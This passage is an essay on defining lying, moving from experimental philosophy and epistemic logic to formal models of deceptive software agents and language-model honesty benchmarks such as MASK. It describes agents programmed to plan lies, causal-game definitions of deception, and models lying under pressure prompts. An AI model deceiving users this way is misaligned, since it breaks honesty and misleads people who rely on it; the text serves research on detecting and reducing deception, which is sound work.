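In the first of these, 167 people read that Jacob was honest or dishonest and that his statement was true or false. They chose among four descriptions, two about trying to tell the truth and two about trying to lie. When he was dishonest but his statement was true, 88% chose "He tried to tell a lie but failed to tell a lie", and 2 of 41 said he succeeded in lying. When he was dishonest and his statement was false, 95% said he succeeded.

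The second experiment had 80 participants. They first said whether Jacob's statement was objectively true or false. They then chose between saying that he tried to lie "and actually did lie" and saying that he tried to lie "but only thinks he lied". Of the 40 people who read the version with a true statement, 4 said that he actually lied, compared with 36 of the 40 who read the version with a false one. Turri and Turri concluded that lying requires falsity and that the wording of the question had produced their earlier result.

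Wiegmann, Samland and Waldmann argued that the new wording was responsible instead. In *Lying Despite Telling the Truth* (2016), which Icard describes in detail, they first tested the idea that people say "lied" to express disapproval. They changed the story's setting to a brutal dictatorship, where Mary would face torture if the agents caught her. The proportion of people who thought Jacob should be blamed for trying to deceive the agents fell from 33% to 16%, but the proportion who said he lied hardly changed, going from 85% to 84%.

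They then repeated the experiments with two-part answers. With the original wording, 22% said that Jacob succeeded in telling a lie. But when the answers ended with "although what he said turned out to be true" or "because what he said turned out to be true", this rose to 72%. The results for "actually did lie" changed in the same way:

| Question about truth first? | Answers mention that the statement was true? | "Actually did lie" |
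|---|---|---|
| yes | no | 26% |
| yes | yes | 58% |
| no | yes | 81% |

Their explanation is that participants look for a sensible reason why an experimenter would separate trying to lie from lying. If none of the answer options mentions that Jacob's statement was true, people choose "failed to tell a lie" to convey that it was. A final experiment, about promises, supports this. Participants read about someone who made a promise and was unable to keep it, and most chose "He tried to make a promise but failed to make a promise", although he had clearly made one.

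### "Thinks she lied"

*Lying, Fast and Slow* returned to the problem with a new story. Anthony comes back from a holiday and asks his neighbour Karen whether her children swam in his pool. She thinks they did but says they didn't. Her belief is true in one version of the story and false in the other.

Some of the 169 participants chose between the plain answers "Karen lied" and "Karen didn't lie". The others chose between "Karen thinks she lied and did actually lie" and a version that ended with "but did not actually lie". Turri and Turri based this second pair on explanations that people gave in a previous experiment, such as "She believed she was lying, but she was in fact telling the truth." When Karen's statement was false, 95% said that she lied, whichever pair they were given. When it was true, 67% of those given the plain answers said that she lied, compared with 26% of those given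 the second pair. Turri and Turri took the difference as evidence that perspective-taking had inflated the earlier figures.

Epistemic logic shows what is peculiar about these answers. Let L be "Karen lied", so that the second answer is B_aL ∧ ¬L.

- On the subjective view, L is B_a¬φ. In KD45, believing that one believes ¬φ is equivalent to believing it, so B_aL is equivalent to L and the answer is a contradiction.
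- On the objective view, L is ¬φ ∧ B_a¬φ. Believing L is then equivalent to B_a¬φ, and the answer as a whole is equivalent to φ ∧ B_a¬φ, which describes an accidentally true lie exactly.

A subjectivist who read the answers literally would choose the first. But if one answer makes no sense to her, she may look for another meaning, such as "Karen thought her statement was false, but it was true".

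Three experiments in 2023 tested whether this was happening, using the version of the story in which the children never went in the pool. The first asked 300 people whether Karen lied. Half of them read an instruction to answer from their own perspective and take all the facts into account. In both groups 73% said yes, so the instruction made no difference. If perspective-taking had caused the high figures, the instruction should have lowered them.

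The second experiment had 600 participants. Half of them were given the answer options about what Karen thinks and were then asked whether their choice meant that she lied. More than 80% of this half chose "thinks she lied but did not actually lie", but 154 of those 266 people then said that Karen did lie. Only about half of the participants given these options answered the two questions consistently, compared with more than 90% of those who had first answered a plain yes-or-no question.

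In the last experiment, 150 people chose between saying that Karen lied, although her statement was true, and saying that she didn't lie, because it was true. 82% chose the first answer. They are unlikely to have overlooked the facts or misunderstood what the question was about.

### "Liar", "lied" and "lied successfully"

Icard approached the dispute by varying the wording of the question in a pilot with 122 people. In one version of the story, John is playing a trivia game when an acquaintance on another team asks him for the capital of Canada. John wants to win and believes the answer is Toronto, so he says Ottawa, which is correct. For this version, 69% agreed that John is a liar, but only 41% that he lied successfully. When John knew the right answer and gave the wrong one, the figures were 75% and 100%.

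A second experiment, with 294 people, used "lied" without the adverb. For the accidentally true lie, 71% agreed that John lied, 67% that he is a liar and 73% that he lied to his colleague Sam. Icard concludes that "lied" follows the subjective definition, while adding "successfully" makes people think about whether the statement was false. But the groups that matter most are small. The 71% is 17 of 24 people, and Icard compared it with only 11 pilot participants who saw "lied successfully" first, 3 of whom agreed.

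"Successfully" is also ambiguous. In the story, the acquaintance trusts John and gives the answer John suggested. John therefore succeeded in being believed, though he hasn't given anyone a false belief about Canada. Icard thinks this may explain why as many as 41% said he lied successfully.

### A typical lie is false

Most people who answer a direct question thus say that an accidentally true lie is a lie. But fewer say so than for a plain lie, even when the answers are simple:

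| Experiment | Plain lie | Accidentally true lie | Honest mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turri and Turri, Jacob and Mary | not tested | 78% | 8% |
| Turri and Turri, quick answers | 90% | 59% | not tested |
| Turri and Turri, slow answers | 94% | 58% | not tested |
| Turri and Turri, plain answers about Karen | 95% | 67% | not tested |
| Icard, "John lied" | 90% | 71% | 8% |

The quick answers come from 47 people who each judged 16 short stories as fast as they could. They also took longer to decide when the statement was true, an average of 1,498 milliseconds compared with 1,292 when it was false. Each story ended with a sentence saying whether the statement was true or false, which might have led people to give this too much weight. In the experiment with slow answers, 125 people read the stories without that sentence and had to think for at least thirty seconds. The results were almost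 the same.

Turri and Turri tried two other methods. When 103 people had to describe a deceptive statement in one word, 58% used "lie" or a related word if the statement was false, and 20% did if it was true. Another 123 people read that Samantha was "replying", "not lying" or "lying" when she told her boss that a colleague was in the board room. They then rated how far they agreed that the colleague was there. Average agreement was 5.39 out of 7 for "replying", 5.90 for "not lying" and 2.29 for "lying".

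This last result is weak evidence for objectivism, because a subjectivist would make the same inference. If Samantha is lying, she believes that her colleague is somewhere else, and she probably knows where he is. The differences in the table are stronger evidence.

Turri and Turri think the best explanation may be that lying is a prototype concept, which people apply by comparing cases with a typical example. Flying is typical of birds, so we recognise a robin as a bird faster than we recognise a penguin as one. If a typical lie is false, an accidentally true lie is an atypical lie, just as a penguin is an atypical bird. Unlike the account they defended in 2015, this one allows a lie to be true. They also consider that people may have several ordinary concepts of lying, but note that this would be hard to distinguish from a flexible prototype by experiment.

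The prototype account fits how children learn the word. Turri and Turri cite a 1990 study by Strichartz and Burton, which found that children between four and seven judge lies almost entirely by whether the statement is false. The logicians' objective lie is therefore fairly close to what a young child means by "lie". The adults in the study gave more weight to the speaker's belief than to the facts.

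Icard offers a different explanation for the effect of falsity. People tend to see a harmful side effect as more intentional than a helpful one, which philosophers call the Knobe effect. Sam loses the point if the answer about Canada is false, but not if it is true, so people may be more willing to accuse John of lying when he has done harm. Experiments could separate the two explanations by testing false lies that happen to help the listener.

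### Robots that lie

The speakers in all these stories are human. In *Can a Robot Lie?* (2021), Markus Kneer found that people were as willing to call a deceptive statement a lie when a robot made it as when a human did. They also attributed an intention to deceive to the robot and blamed it to a similar extent.

The traditional definition, read literally, excludes lying by robots because it requires a person to make the statement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that it also rules out lying to a robot, unless the speaker takes the robot for a person. Ordinary speakers seem less strict, at least about who can lie. But their answers don't show that robots have beliefs, and the precondition B_a¬φ can't be true of a speaker without beliefs.

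### From usage to a formula

Turri and Turri argue that lying is a social category and probably has no hidden nature for science to discover, unlike physical motion, about which most people can be badly wrong. If so, competent speakers are a good guide to what the word means, and a formula meant to define lying should match their judgments in clear cases. The precondition B_a¬φ matches them much better than ¬φ does. It also matches them better than the objectivist conjunction, although a substantial minority of people would prefer the conjunction.

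However, a survey cannot show that either operator is defective. The reduction axioms for ¡φ would remain valid if we renamed it "false announcement", and we could still use it to work out what a traveller believes after hearing a falsehood. We could also add the objectivist's lie to agent announcement logic by keeping the update ‡_aφ and changing the precondition to ¬φ ∧ B_a¬φ, and the listener would end up with the same beliefs as under the original precondition.

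A precondition is also either true or false at a world, so it can't represent one lie as more typical than another. In every story described here, the speaker has a definite opinion, so the answers don't show whether people would count a bluff as a lie.

The two sides are closer on practical matters than their definitions suggest. In 2015 Turri and Turri pointed out that if lies must be false, no brain scan can detect one, because a scan can at best show that a suspect believes his associate is in Paris, not whether the associate is there. They suggested calling the scanners dishonesty detectors. They also thought that when a politician misleads the public, people should worry less about whether he "lied" and more about whether he was dishonest, which doesn't depend on whether his statement was true.

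## Software agents that deceive: intention, planning and automatic checking

A politician can mislead the public without saying anything false, and so can a program that sells insurance or negotiates a price. The announcement operators cannot represent this as dishonesty, because they depend only on whether the speaker believes her own words. Van Ditmarsch acknowledges several omissions:

- Intention: A liar usually wants people to believe her, but the precondition B_a¬φ doesn't cover what she wants.
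- Agency: The logic cannot distinguish a's truthful announcement of φ from a middleman's announcement that a believes φ.
- Limited reasoning: Agents never overlook a contradiction, and a liar has no trouble remembering what she told to whom.
- Confidence: A listener believes a lie completely or not at all, and repetition doesn't make him any surer.

AI researchers have filled some of these gaps. In doing so, they had to decide whether deception requires a false belief, and they disagree.

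### Adding intention

*A Formal Account of Dishonesty* (Sakama, Caminada and Herzig, 2014) presents a logic called BIC, with operators for belief, intention and communication. I_aφ means "a intends φ", and C_abφ means "a communicates φ to b". Each operator has its own arrows between worlds. Belief satisfies KD45, while intentions and messages need only be consistent. Further axioms, such as I_aφ → B_aI_aφ, make agents aware of what they intend and communicate.

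| Act | Formula |
|---|---|
| Sincere communication | C_abφ ∧ B_aφ |
| Lie | C_abφ ∧ B_a¬φ ∧ I_aB_bφ |
| Lie about truthfulness | C_abφ ∧ B_a¬φ ∧ I_aB_bB_aφ |
| Bullshit | C_abφ ∧ ¬B_aφ ∧ ¬B_a¬φ |
| Intentional bullshit | C_abφ ∧ ¬B_aφ ∧ ¬B_a¬φ ∧ I_aB_bφ |

A speaker can tell a lie about truthfulness even when she can't expect the listener to accept what she says. Suppose a crime boss has discovered that one of his men is an undercover FBI agent, but the agent doesn't know he has been discovered. The boss tells him that there are no informants in the organisation. The boss can't intend the agent to believe this, but he can intend the agent to think that the boss believes it.

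The formula for "bullshit", a term from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, has the same belief condition as van Ditmarsch's bluff. For example, a financial consultant paid by the hour may recommend stocks without knowing whether they are a good investment. He doesn't care whether his client believes they are, as long as the client thinks the advice is based on expertise. A salesperson on commission who praises a product she knows nothing about does want the customer to believe her, so her bullshit is intentional.

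None of these formulas requires φ to be true or false. If a guard thinks a bridge is closed and tells a traveller that it is open, intending him to believe it, she is lying even if the bridge has reopened. If she has no idea whether the bridge is open, her statement is bullshit whether or not it is true. Caminada's earlier definition, in *Truth, Lies and BS*, uses S5 and requires the speaker to know that her statement is false, so it doesn't count the guard's accidentally true statement as a lie.

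Intention matters most when the speaker believes what she says. In another example from Sakama and colleagues, John wants Mary to marry him and tells her that he has a permanent position at a company. He doesn't mention that the company is almost bankrupt, because he wants her to conclude that his income is stable. Agent announcement logic classifies his statement as truthful, whereas BIC classifies it as a half-truth, because John sincerely communicates one thing to make Mary believe another that he thinks is false. Under the paper's maxims, dishonest agents should prefer half-truths to lies, bullshit and withholding information.

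The intention operator is idealised in the same way as belief. An agent who intends something also intends all its logical consequences, so a guard who intends the traveller to believe that the bridge is open also intends him to believe that it is open or on fire. Every agent also intends every tautology and communicates every tautology to everyone.

Whether an agent lies in BIC doesn't depend on whether anyone believes her. Deception does depend on this, so Sakama and colleagues sketch an extension in which χ ⇒ ψ means that ψ is true as a consequence of χ. Writing LIE_ab(φ) for the formula for lying, they define deception by lying as:

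LIE_ab(φ) ⇒ B_bφ

They describe deception as causing someone to have a false belief, but their formula doesn't require φ to be false. Under the formula, the guard at the reopened bridge deceives the traveller if he believes her, even though his new belief about the bridge is true. Adding ¬φ would make the formula match the description.

Another solution would be to start from the lie about truthfulness and require that it cause B_bB_aφ, a belief that is always false when the speaker is lying. Under this version, the guard would count as deceiving the traveller about what she thinks, as Augustine held.

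### Deception in causal games

Francis Rhys Ward and three co-authors proposed a definition of deception in 2023 that describes agents entirely by their behaviour. It uses structural causal games, which combine game theory with diagrams of cause and effect. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate it as follows. Agent S deceives agent T about φ if:

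- S intentionally causes T's decision;
- T believes φ, and φ is false;
- S does not believe φ.

An agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that φ is false. It intends an outcome if the outcome is its reason for choosing one policy over another. If the outcome were guaranteed anyway, it would be willing to switch to the other policy.

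In the paper's main example, S is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak. S knows which it is and can defend or retreat. T sees this choice and then decides whether to attack, which it wants to do only if S is weak. S gets 2 points if T doesn't attack, plus 1 point for defending when strong or retreating when weak. In equilibrium S always defends, and T attacks only if S retreats.

When S is weak, T holds back as though it had seen that S was strong, so T has a false belief. S intends this result, because a weak S would retreat and collect the extra point if T were certain not to attack. S would defend whatever its type, so it believes neither that it is strong nor that it is weak, even though it has observed its type. If the definition required S to believe that φ was false, this game would not involve deception. It requires only that S not believe φ, so it doesn't separate lies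 from bluffs.

We can build a similar game for the bridge. Suppose the bridge is open with probability 0.9, and the guard reads a report that is right 95% of the time. She gets 2 points if the traveller heads for the bridge and 1 point for passing on the report accurately. The traveller wants to take the bridge only if it is open. In equilibrium, the guard always says "open" and the traveller takes the bridge, though he would take a detour if she said "closed".

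Suppose the report reads "closed" but the bridge has reopened. The traveller correctly believes that the bridge is open, so the guard deceives him only about the report. If he had seen that it read "closed", the probability that the bridge was closed would have been about 68%, and he would have made the detour. He therefore acts as though it read "open", as she intends.

An honest guard who passes on a mistaken report doesn't deceive the traveller. She would have said "closed" if she had seen that the bridge was closed, so she counts as believing what she says.

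### Programs that model their target

*Lies, Bullshit, and Deception in Agent-Oriented Programming Languages* (Panisson, Sarkadi and colleagues, 2018) discusses how these forms of dishonesty differ in languages for programming agents with beliefs and goals. Many programs in these languages treat whatever they cannot derive as false. A program that did this with p would believe ¬p whenever it was ignorant about p, so its bullshit about p would become a lie. To distinguish lies from bullshit, the program must record explicitly which statements it believes to be false.

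*Modelling Deception Using Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems* (Sarkadi, Panisson and colleagues, 2019) describes a program called Donald that tries to deceive another called Ivan. For each answer it could give, Donald adds the answer to its model of Ivan's beliefs and works out what Ivan would conclude. If this is the conclusion Donald wants, it estimates its chance of success by multiplying its estimate of Ivan's trust by its confidence in its model of Ivan.

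A reckless Donald needs an estimate of at least 0.25 to attempt deception, while a cautious one needs at least 0.75. If the two numbers are 0.8 and 0.7, the estimate is 0.56, so only the reckless Donald goes ahead. Ivan has similar thresholds for accepting an answer, and believes the opposite if it distrusts Donald. This model includes some of the uncertainty that van Ditmarsch leaves out, but the paper doesn't explain how to calculate the numbers.

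Deception succeeds if Ivan reaches the conclusion that Donald wants and Donald believes this conclusion is false. Whether it really is false doesn't matter. The definitions therefore disagree about the guard at the reopened bridge, if the traveller believes her:

| Definition | Speaker's attitude to φ | Must φ be false? | Does she deceive him about the bridge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sakama and colleagues, in words | not specified | yes | no |
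| Sakama and colleagues, formula | believes it is false | no | yes |
| Sahbane and colleagues | does not believe it | yes | no |
| Sarkadi and colleagues | believes it is false | no | yes |

### Checking models automatically

A model checker is a program that checks whether a formula is true in a given model. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues used one called DEMO to analyse their coin version of Liar's Dice. Each player starts with five euros, and the program tracks the players' money as well as their beliefs. It covers all six ways the game can go. For example, if player a sees tails but announces heads and player b gives up, a gains one euro and b never learns how the coin landed. If b instead pays to see the coin, a loses two euros.

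DEMO also confirms that the model is still an S5 model after every announcement, so nobody has acquired a false belief. This result follows directly from how the announcements are modelled, since they change the stakes but not b's beliefs. The same test would be more informative for a protocol in which listeners might believe what they hear.

DEMO can check a particular play of the game, but it doesn't find the best strategy. A separate calculation in the paper shows that a wins a third of a euro per game on average in equilibrium. The paper states that an honest a would win only a sixth against the same opponent, but its payoff table gives a third for honesty too. Lying benefits a because b takes the possibility into account. If b knew that a never lied, b would give up whenever a announced heads, and a would win nothing on average.

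Schwarzentruber (2017) suggests using a model checker to detect lies. If agents always consider the actual world possible unless someone lies, an agent whose beliefs become inconsistent has detected a lie. With the operator for a speaker outside the model, the announced formula φ is false, because the listener had already ruled it out. With the operator for a speaker inside the model, the listener had ruled out only that the speaker believed φ, so the speaker was lying or bluffing, but φ may be true.

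Van Ditmarsch left open how hard it is to check formulas about lies. Checking is easy if the model is finite and all its worlds are listed. To evaluate [¡_aφ]ψ, we only check the precondition, delete some of the listeners' arrows and evaluate ψ in the new model. Each part of a formula is evaluated in only one model, so the time grows roughly in proportion to the length of the formula times the size of the model. The six-event model for sceptical listeners is not much harder, because exactly one event can happen at each world, so the number of worlds stays the same.

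Checking whether a formula is true in at least one model is harder. For lies by an outside speaker, van Ditmarsch thought this problem was probably in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with memory polynomial in the length of the input. He also suggested that the amount of computation needed to lie might discourage lying, as in some voting systems where working out a useful insincere vote is too hard.

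The size of the model is often the main difficulty. Thirty independent facts give more than a billion possible worlds. SMCDEL, a newer model checker, avoids listing them by describing sets of worlds with Boolean formulas.

Sahbane and colleagues check for deception in causal games by going through every setting, meaning every combination of values for the chance variables. Their algorithm rejects a policy if it leads to deception in any setting, so it would reject the guard's policy of always saying "open", even if we checked only for deception about the bridge. That policy leads to such deception when the bridge is closed and the report says so, though not when the bridge has reopened.

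They use this check to train honest agents. Their method, shielding, starts from a policy known to be safe and replaces it with a better one only if that policy passes the check. They compare it with a method that removes the agent's influence on its target during training. Both methods produce an honest agent in the game about attacking. In a second game, the agent can earn points only by influencing the target's guess about a number, and it sometimes earns more if the guess is wrong. An agent without influence learns nothing in this game, while one trained with shielding learns to report the number honestly. The second game has only six settings, and the researchers warn that checking every setting may be impossible in realistic problems.

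### Planning a lie

In epistemic planning, the goal is a formula about what agents believe. The planner searches for actions that make the formula true, whereas a model checker can test a plan it is given. *Multi-agent Epistemic Planning with Inconsistent Beliefs, Trust and Lies* (Fabiano and Dovier, 2021) extends a planner called EFP to handle lies. *Planning in Multi-Agent Domains with Untruthful Announcements* (Pham, Son and Pontelli, 2023) develops another version, EFP3.0. The paper's "lying" announcements of φ require the speaker to believe ¬φ, and its "misleading" announcements are what van Ditmarsch calls bluffs.

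In one example, three agents are in a room with a locked box that contains a coin. Agent A has the key and wants to know which side is up, while making B and C believe the opposite. The coin shows tails. After signalling to B and C to look at the box, A can open it, look inside and announce heads. Opening the box and looking inside matter because A doesn't know in advance which announcement would be a lie.

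A listener in EFP3.0 rejects an announcement if he already believes the opposite or can tell that the speaker is being untruthful. Otherwise he believes it. This avoids the inconsistent beliefs of credulous listeners, but takes little account of doubts about the speaker's competence. A traveller who thinks the guard may be honestly mistaken would still believe her when she says the bridge is open. Liau's "cautious trust", which Sakama and colleagues describe, is stricter because it requires the listener to believe both that the speaker believes what she says and that what she believes is true.

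Planning with lies can also take a lot of computation. The update for a lie in EFP3.0 has six events, and three or four of them can happen at each world. One lie can therefore make the model up to four times as large, and five lies can make it about a thousand times as large, unless the planner removes redundant worlds.

The result also depends on whose information the planner starts from. Suppose the guard wants the traveller to have a false belief, so the goal is ¬p ∧ B_bp, where p means that the bridge is open. If the bridge has reopened, a planner that starts from the actual world can't find an announcement that achieves this. A planner that starts from the world the guard considers possible will recommend saying "open", and the plan will fail without her noticing. If the goal is just B_bp, both planners can recommend the same lie, and it works.

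Singh and Khemani (2020), in *Subjective Knowledge and Reasoning About Agents in Multi-Agent Systems*, consider lies about which agents exist. In the children's book *The Gruffalo*, a mouse scares off predators by saying that he is meeting a monster called a gruffalo for dinner. He thinks he has invented the gruffalo, but then he meets a real one. His claim that gruffalos exist was a lie that happened to be true, although his claim about the dinner plans was false.

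### Banning false messages or insincere ones

Suppose a shop uses a program to tell customers whether an item is in stock. The program relies on a database, which is sometimes wrong. The shop could adopt either of two rules:

- Truth rule: send φ only if φ is true.
- Sincerity rule: send φ only if the program believes φ, meaning that the database supports it.

The table shows when each rule allows the program to say "in stock".

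| Item | Database entry | Truth rule | Sincerity rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| in stock | in stock | allowed | allowed |
| sold out | in stock | forbidden | allowed |
| in stock | sold out | allowed | forbidden |
| sold out | sold out | forbidden | forbidden |

If the database has no entry for the item, the sincerity rule forbids both "in stock" and "sold out", while the truth rule allows whichever is true.

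The program can always obey the sincerity rule by checking its database before it sends a message. It can't guarantee that it obeys the truth rule, because it has the same information whether or not the database entry is correct. To be sure of satisfying both rules, it must either send nothing or send only statements such as "The database lists this item as in stock".

A program can also obey the truth rule while breaking the sincerity rule. Suppose that a fault has reversed every entry in the database and that the program always tells customers the opposite of what the database records. All its messages are true, like the statements of Smullyan's insane vampires. Once somebody repairs the database, its new messages will all be false, whereas a program that followed the sincerity rule would then send only true ones.

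Neither rule prevents half-truths. If the item is sold out, the program could say "We had a delivery this morning" so that the customer assumes the item is available and visits the shop. The statement is true, and the program believes it. A rule against this would have to mention what the program intends the customer to conclude. The causal-game definition could also cover it, because it concerns the customer's beliefs and decisions rather than the literal content of the message.

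An inspector can check the truth rule by comparing the messages with the shelves, without knowing how the program works. She can check the sincerity rule only if she knows what the program believed when it sent each message. She can look that up in this program's database, but a language model has no such list of its beliefs.

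## Language models: telling dishonesty from error

A language model is a program that learns to predict text, and most chatbots run on one. It stores what it learns in billions of numbers, and nobody can tell from these numbers whether it believes, for example, that an item is in stock. To apply the precondition B_m¬φ to a language model m, researchers need another way to decide whether m believes φ, believes ¬φ or believes neither.

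They could avoid the problem by judging only whether its statements are true. *Truthful AI* (2021), by Owain Evans and colleagues, defined honesty separately from truthfulness and proposed ways to judge whether an AI system's statement is a "negligent falsehood". Honesty corresponds to the shop's sincerity rule and truthfulness to its truth rule. People often confuse the two. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, complain that AI developers treat scores on factual tests as measures of honesty. A system with more knowledge will score higher on such a test even if it lies just as often.

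### Finding out what a language model believes

The simplest way to find out what a language model believes is to ask it, using a prompt (the text the model receives) that gives it no reason to answer falsely. Researchers treat the reply as the model's belief. If the model gives the opposite answer under pressure, they count that answer as a lie.

This assumes that pressure changes only what the language model says. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that a prompt can also change what the model believes. They told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a different language model, and then found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim. They think the prompt gave Gemini a false belief about its identity, so that "I am Qwen" was an honest mistake. Telling Gemini to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect.

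Researchers can also check whether answers to related questions agree. A language model that believes a bridge is closed should answer that it is closed however we phrase the question, and should direct drivers to another route. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) estimates the state of a language model's belief by checking whether the model consistently predicts both a fact and its neighbouring facts.

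Probes use the language model's internal activations instead, which are long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. A probe is a small separate program that uses some of these numbers to estimate whether the language model represents a sentence as true. Researchers train the probe on sentences they know to be true or false, such as "Paris is the capital of France", and then apply it to others.

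### Conditions for calling it a belief

People may be willing to call a robot a liar, but that doesn't settle whether these methods find beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions for an internal state to count as belief-like:

- Accuracy: it is mostly right about things the language model should know.
- Coherence: it is roughly consistent, covers logical combinations of sentences, and stays the same when we rephrase them.
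- Uniformity: it takes the same form across subjects, so a method that finds beliefs about cities also finds beliefs about numbers.
- Use: the language model relies on it in working out what to say.

A state can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree, and no single condition is enough. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier tested probes that other researchers trained for accuracy alone. The probes were right more than 80% of the time on a set of common facts, but 40% to 60% of the time once the set included sentences with "not". The probes had detected a property that correlated with truth in the original sentences. Many properties correlate with truth, such as being easy to verify online or being believed by most Westerners.

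Researchers can test whether a model uses the activations that supposedly mark a sentence as true by altering them and checking whether its answers get worse. The results are harder to interpret for beliefs than for grammar, because honest and deceptive systems both benefit from true beliefs but use them differently.

The accuracy condition applies only to subjects where we expect the language model to be right, so it does not rule out accidentally true lies, which require a false belief. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to interpreting a foreign speaker. We have to assume that she is right about the chairs in the room before we can discover that she is wrong about monetary policy.

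Some sceptics object that a language model doesn't know anything because it only predicts the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's goal with how it achieves that goal. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet we track the truth in many areas because doing so helped us reproduce. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) examines two strategies for debunking the idea that language models have minds, and finds that both tend to assume their conclusion.

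Another objection is that language models represent the world, but these representations are not beliefs. *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that truth is the standard of correctness for beliefs, so a false belief is defective. Other mental states have other standards. A novelist who pictures a city in detail makes no mistake if the city doesn't exist, and a language model continuing a story may be in a similar position.

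In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) hold that statements about a language model's degree of confidence are meant literally, and that it is plausible, though unproven, that such states exist. They add that even if these states exist, the methods for measuring them may give the wrong results.

Smith and colleagues take the more practical view that a system has a belief to the extent that attributing it helps us predict what the system does. They concede that it is difficult to attribute beliefs to language models this way. We can work out what an animal believes from its actions because we know roughly what it wants, but we know much less about what a language model wants, if anything. A chatbot also does little except talk, so we can't compare what it says with what it does.

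Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested how well such predictions work. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden enemy in the party game Werewolf, and forecasting social science experiments. They gave language models 16 prompts for each case, some asking how likely something was and others asking for a decision that depended on it. They inferred a degree of belief, a single number between 0 and 1, from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest.

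For the most capable language models, the predictions ranked between 80% and 95% of cases correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Predictions for weaker ones were much less accurate. For the best language models, the answer to a single direct question about the probability was nearly as informative as all the other answers together. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with every result and still deny that these are beliefs. But their results suggest that B_mφ can have a fairly stable value, at least where the language model has no reason to mislead anyone. Turning a number into a yes-or-no belief still requires a cutoff, and the choice of cutoff determines which statements count as lies and which as bluffs.

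### Scoring lies against beliefs

The MASK benchmark applies the first two methods, neutral questions and consistency checks, to 1,500 examples. Each concerns a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. A "pressure prompt" gives the language model a reason to state something false, for instance in a press release. In separate conversations, researchers ask about the same proposition three times without pressure, and add two indirect questions if it has a yes-or-no answer. Another language model then identifies the answer given in each reply. On 150 examples that Ren and colleagues labelled by hand, the automatic results agreed with theirs 86.4% of the time.

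MASK counts a statement made under pressure as a lie if it differs from the language model's belief, and as honest if it matches. A reply falls into neither category if the model evades the question or has no consistent belief. The correct answer is used only for a separate accuracy score, which compares the belief with the facts.

A statement that the language model believes is false is therefore a lie even if the statement is true, and a false statement that the model believes is honest but inaccurate. This definition adds an intention to deceive to the subjective definition. Ren and colleagues build the intention into the scenarios and don't check whether the model has it, whereas under the causal definition in the previous section it is inferred from behaviour.

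MASK would score accidentally true lies correctly, but it should contain few of them because the pressure always favours a false answer. On a yes-or-no question, a language model with a false belief is pressured to say what it already believes, so it can give in and still be honest. This may make badly informed language models look slightly more honest than they are.

The table gives results for four of the language models that Ren and colleagues tested, all of which newer ones have since replaced.

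| Language model | Honest | Lie | Neither | Accurate beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% | 82.2% |
| GPT-4o | 21.8% | 44.5% | 33.7% | 78.6% |
| Grok 2 | 14.2% | 63.0% | 22.8% | 72.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9% | 13.1% | 73.0% | 23.0% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was honest more often than any other model in the MASK study. But the main honesty score is the percentage of examples without a lie, and Claude's 73.4% is lower than the 86.9% of Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model. Llama tells few lies largely because it often evades the question or has no settled belief to contradict. If it confidently states something it has no settled belief about, van Ditmarsch would call the statement a bluff, and MASK does not penalise it.

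This complicates one of the paper's main findings. Across 27 language models, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a correlation of 0.87) but lower honesty scores (−0.60). When Ren and colleagues left out examples where a model had no belief, the correlation with honesty was weaker but still negative.

The scores also depend on instructions. Adding a request to be honest raised the score of the small language model Llama-2-7B by about 12 points, though the request gave the model no new facts. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes a similar gain, from 44.8% to 56.8%, after researchers prompted a language model to consider what it knew and whether its instructions conflicted.

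Smith and colleagues doubt that every response counted as a lie in MASK is really a lie. One prompt casts the language model as a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with dialogue and stage directions, as if it were writing a story. An actor who says false things on stage is not lying, and the model may not have been lying either.

Ren and colleagues checked their results by asking GPT-4o afterwards, outside its role, whether it had lied. Its answers matched their labels in 83.6% of the clearly honest or dishonest cases. This supports the view that GPT-4o had said things it did not believe, but it doesn't answer the objection about acting, since an actor would also admit that her lines were false.

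### A thousand answers

An invented example shows how much it matters whether we check for false statements or insincere ones. Suppose a language model has a belief about each of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and 90% of these beliefs are right. It answers 900 of the questions sincerely and lies on the other 100. Its beliefs are equally accurate in both groups.

| | Belief is right | Belief is wrong | Total |
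|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere answers | 810 honest truths | 90 honest mistakes | 900 |
| Lies | 90 plain lies | 10 accidentally true lies | 100 |

A perfect fact-checker flags every false answer, here 90 honest mistakes and 90 plain lies. It misses the 10 lies that happen to be true. If we punished the language model for every flagged answer, half of the punishments would be for honest mistakes.

In general, let q be the proportion of beliefs that are right and r the proportion of answers that are lies. The proportion of flagged answers that are lies is then:

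rq / (rq + (1 − r)(1 − q))

If q is 99% instead of 90%, the share of false answers that are lies rises from 50% to about 92%. If q stays at 90% but only 1% of answers are lies, that share falls to about 8%. Checking facts is therefore a poor way to find lies when they are much rarer than mistakes.

The calculation depends on the questions having only two answers. Accidentally true lies will be rarer when a question has many possible answers. For example, if a language model wrongly believes that a bridge opened in 1930 and lies about the date, it will probably give another wrong date.

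If researchers now keep only the 900 questions on which the language model's belief is right, the fact-checker will flag all 90 plain lies and nothing else, so it will look like a perfect lie detector. But it is wrong about all 100 questions they discarded, and only those questions could distinguish it from a detector that follows the model's beliefs.

### Testing lie detectors

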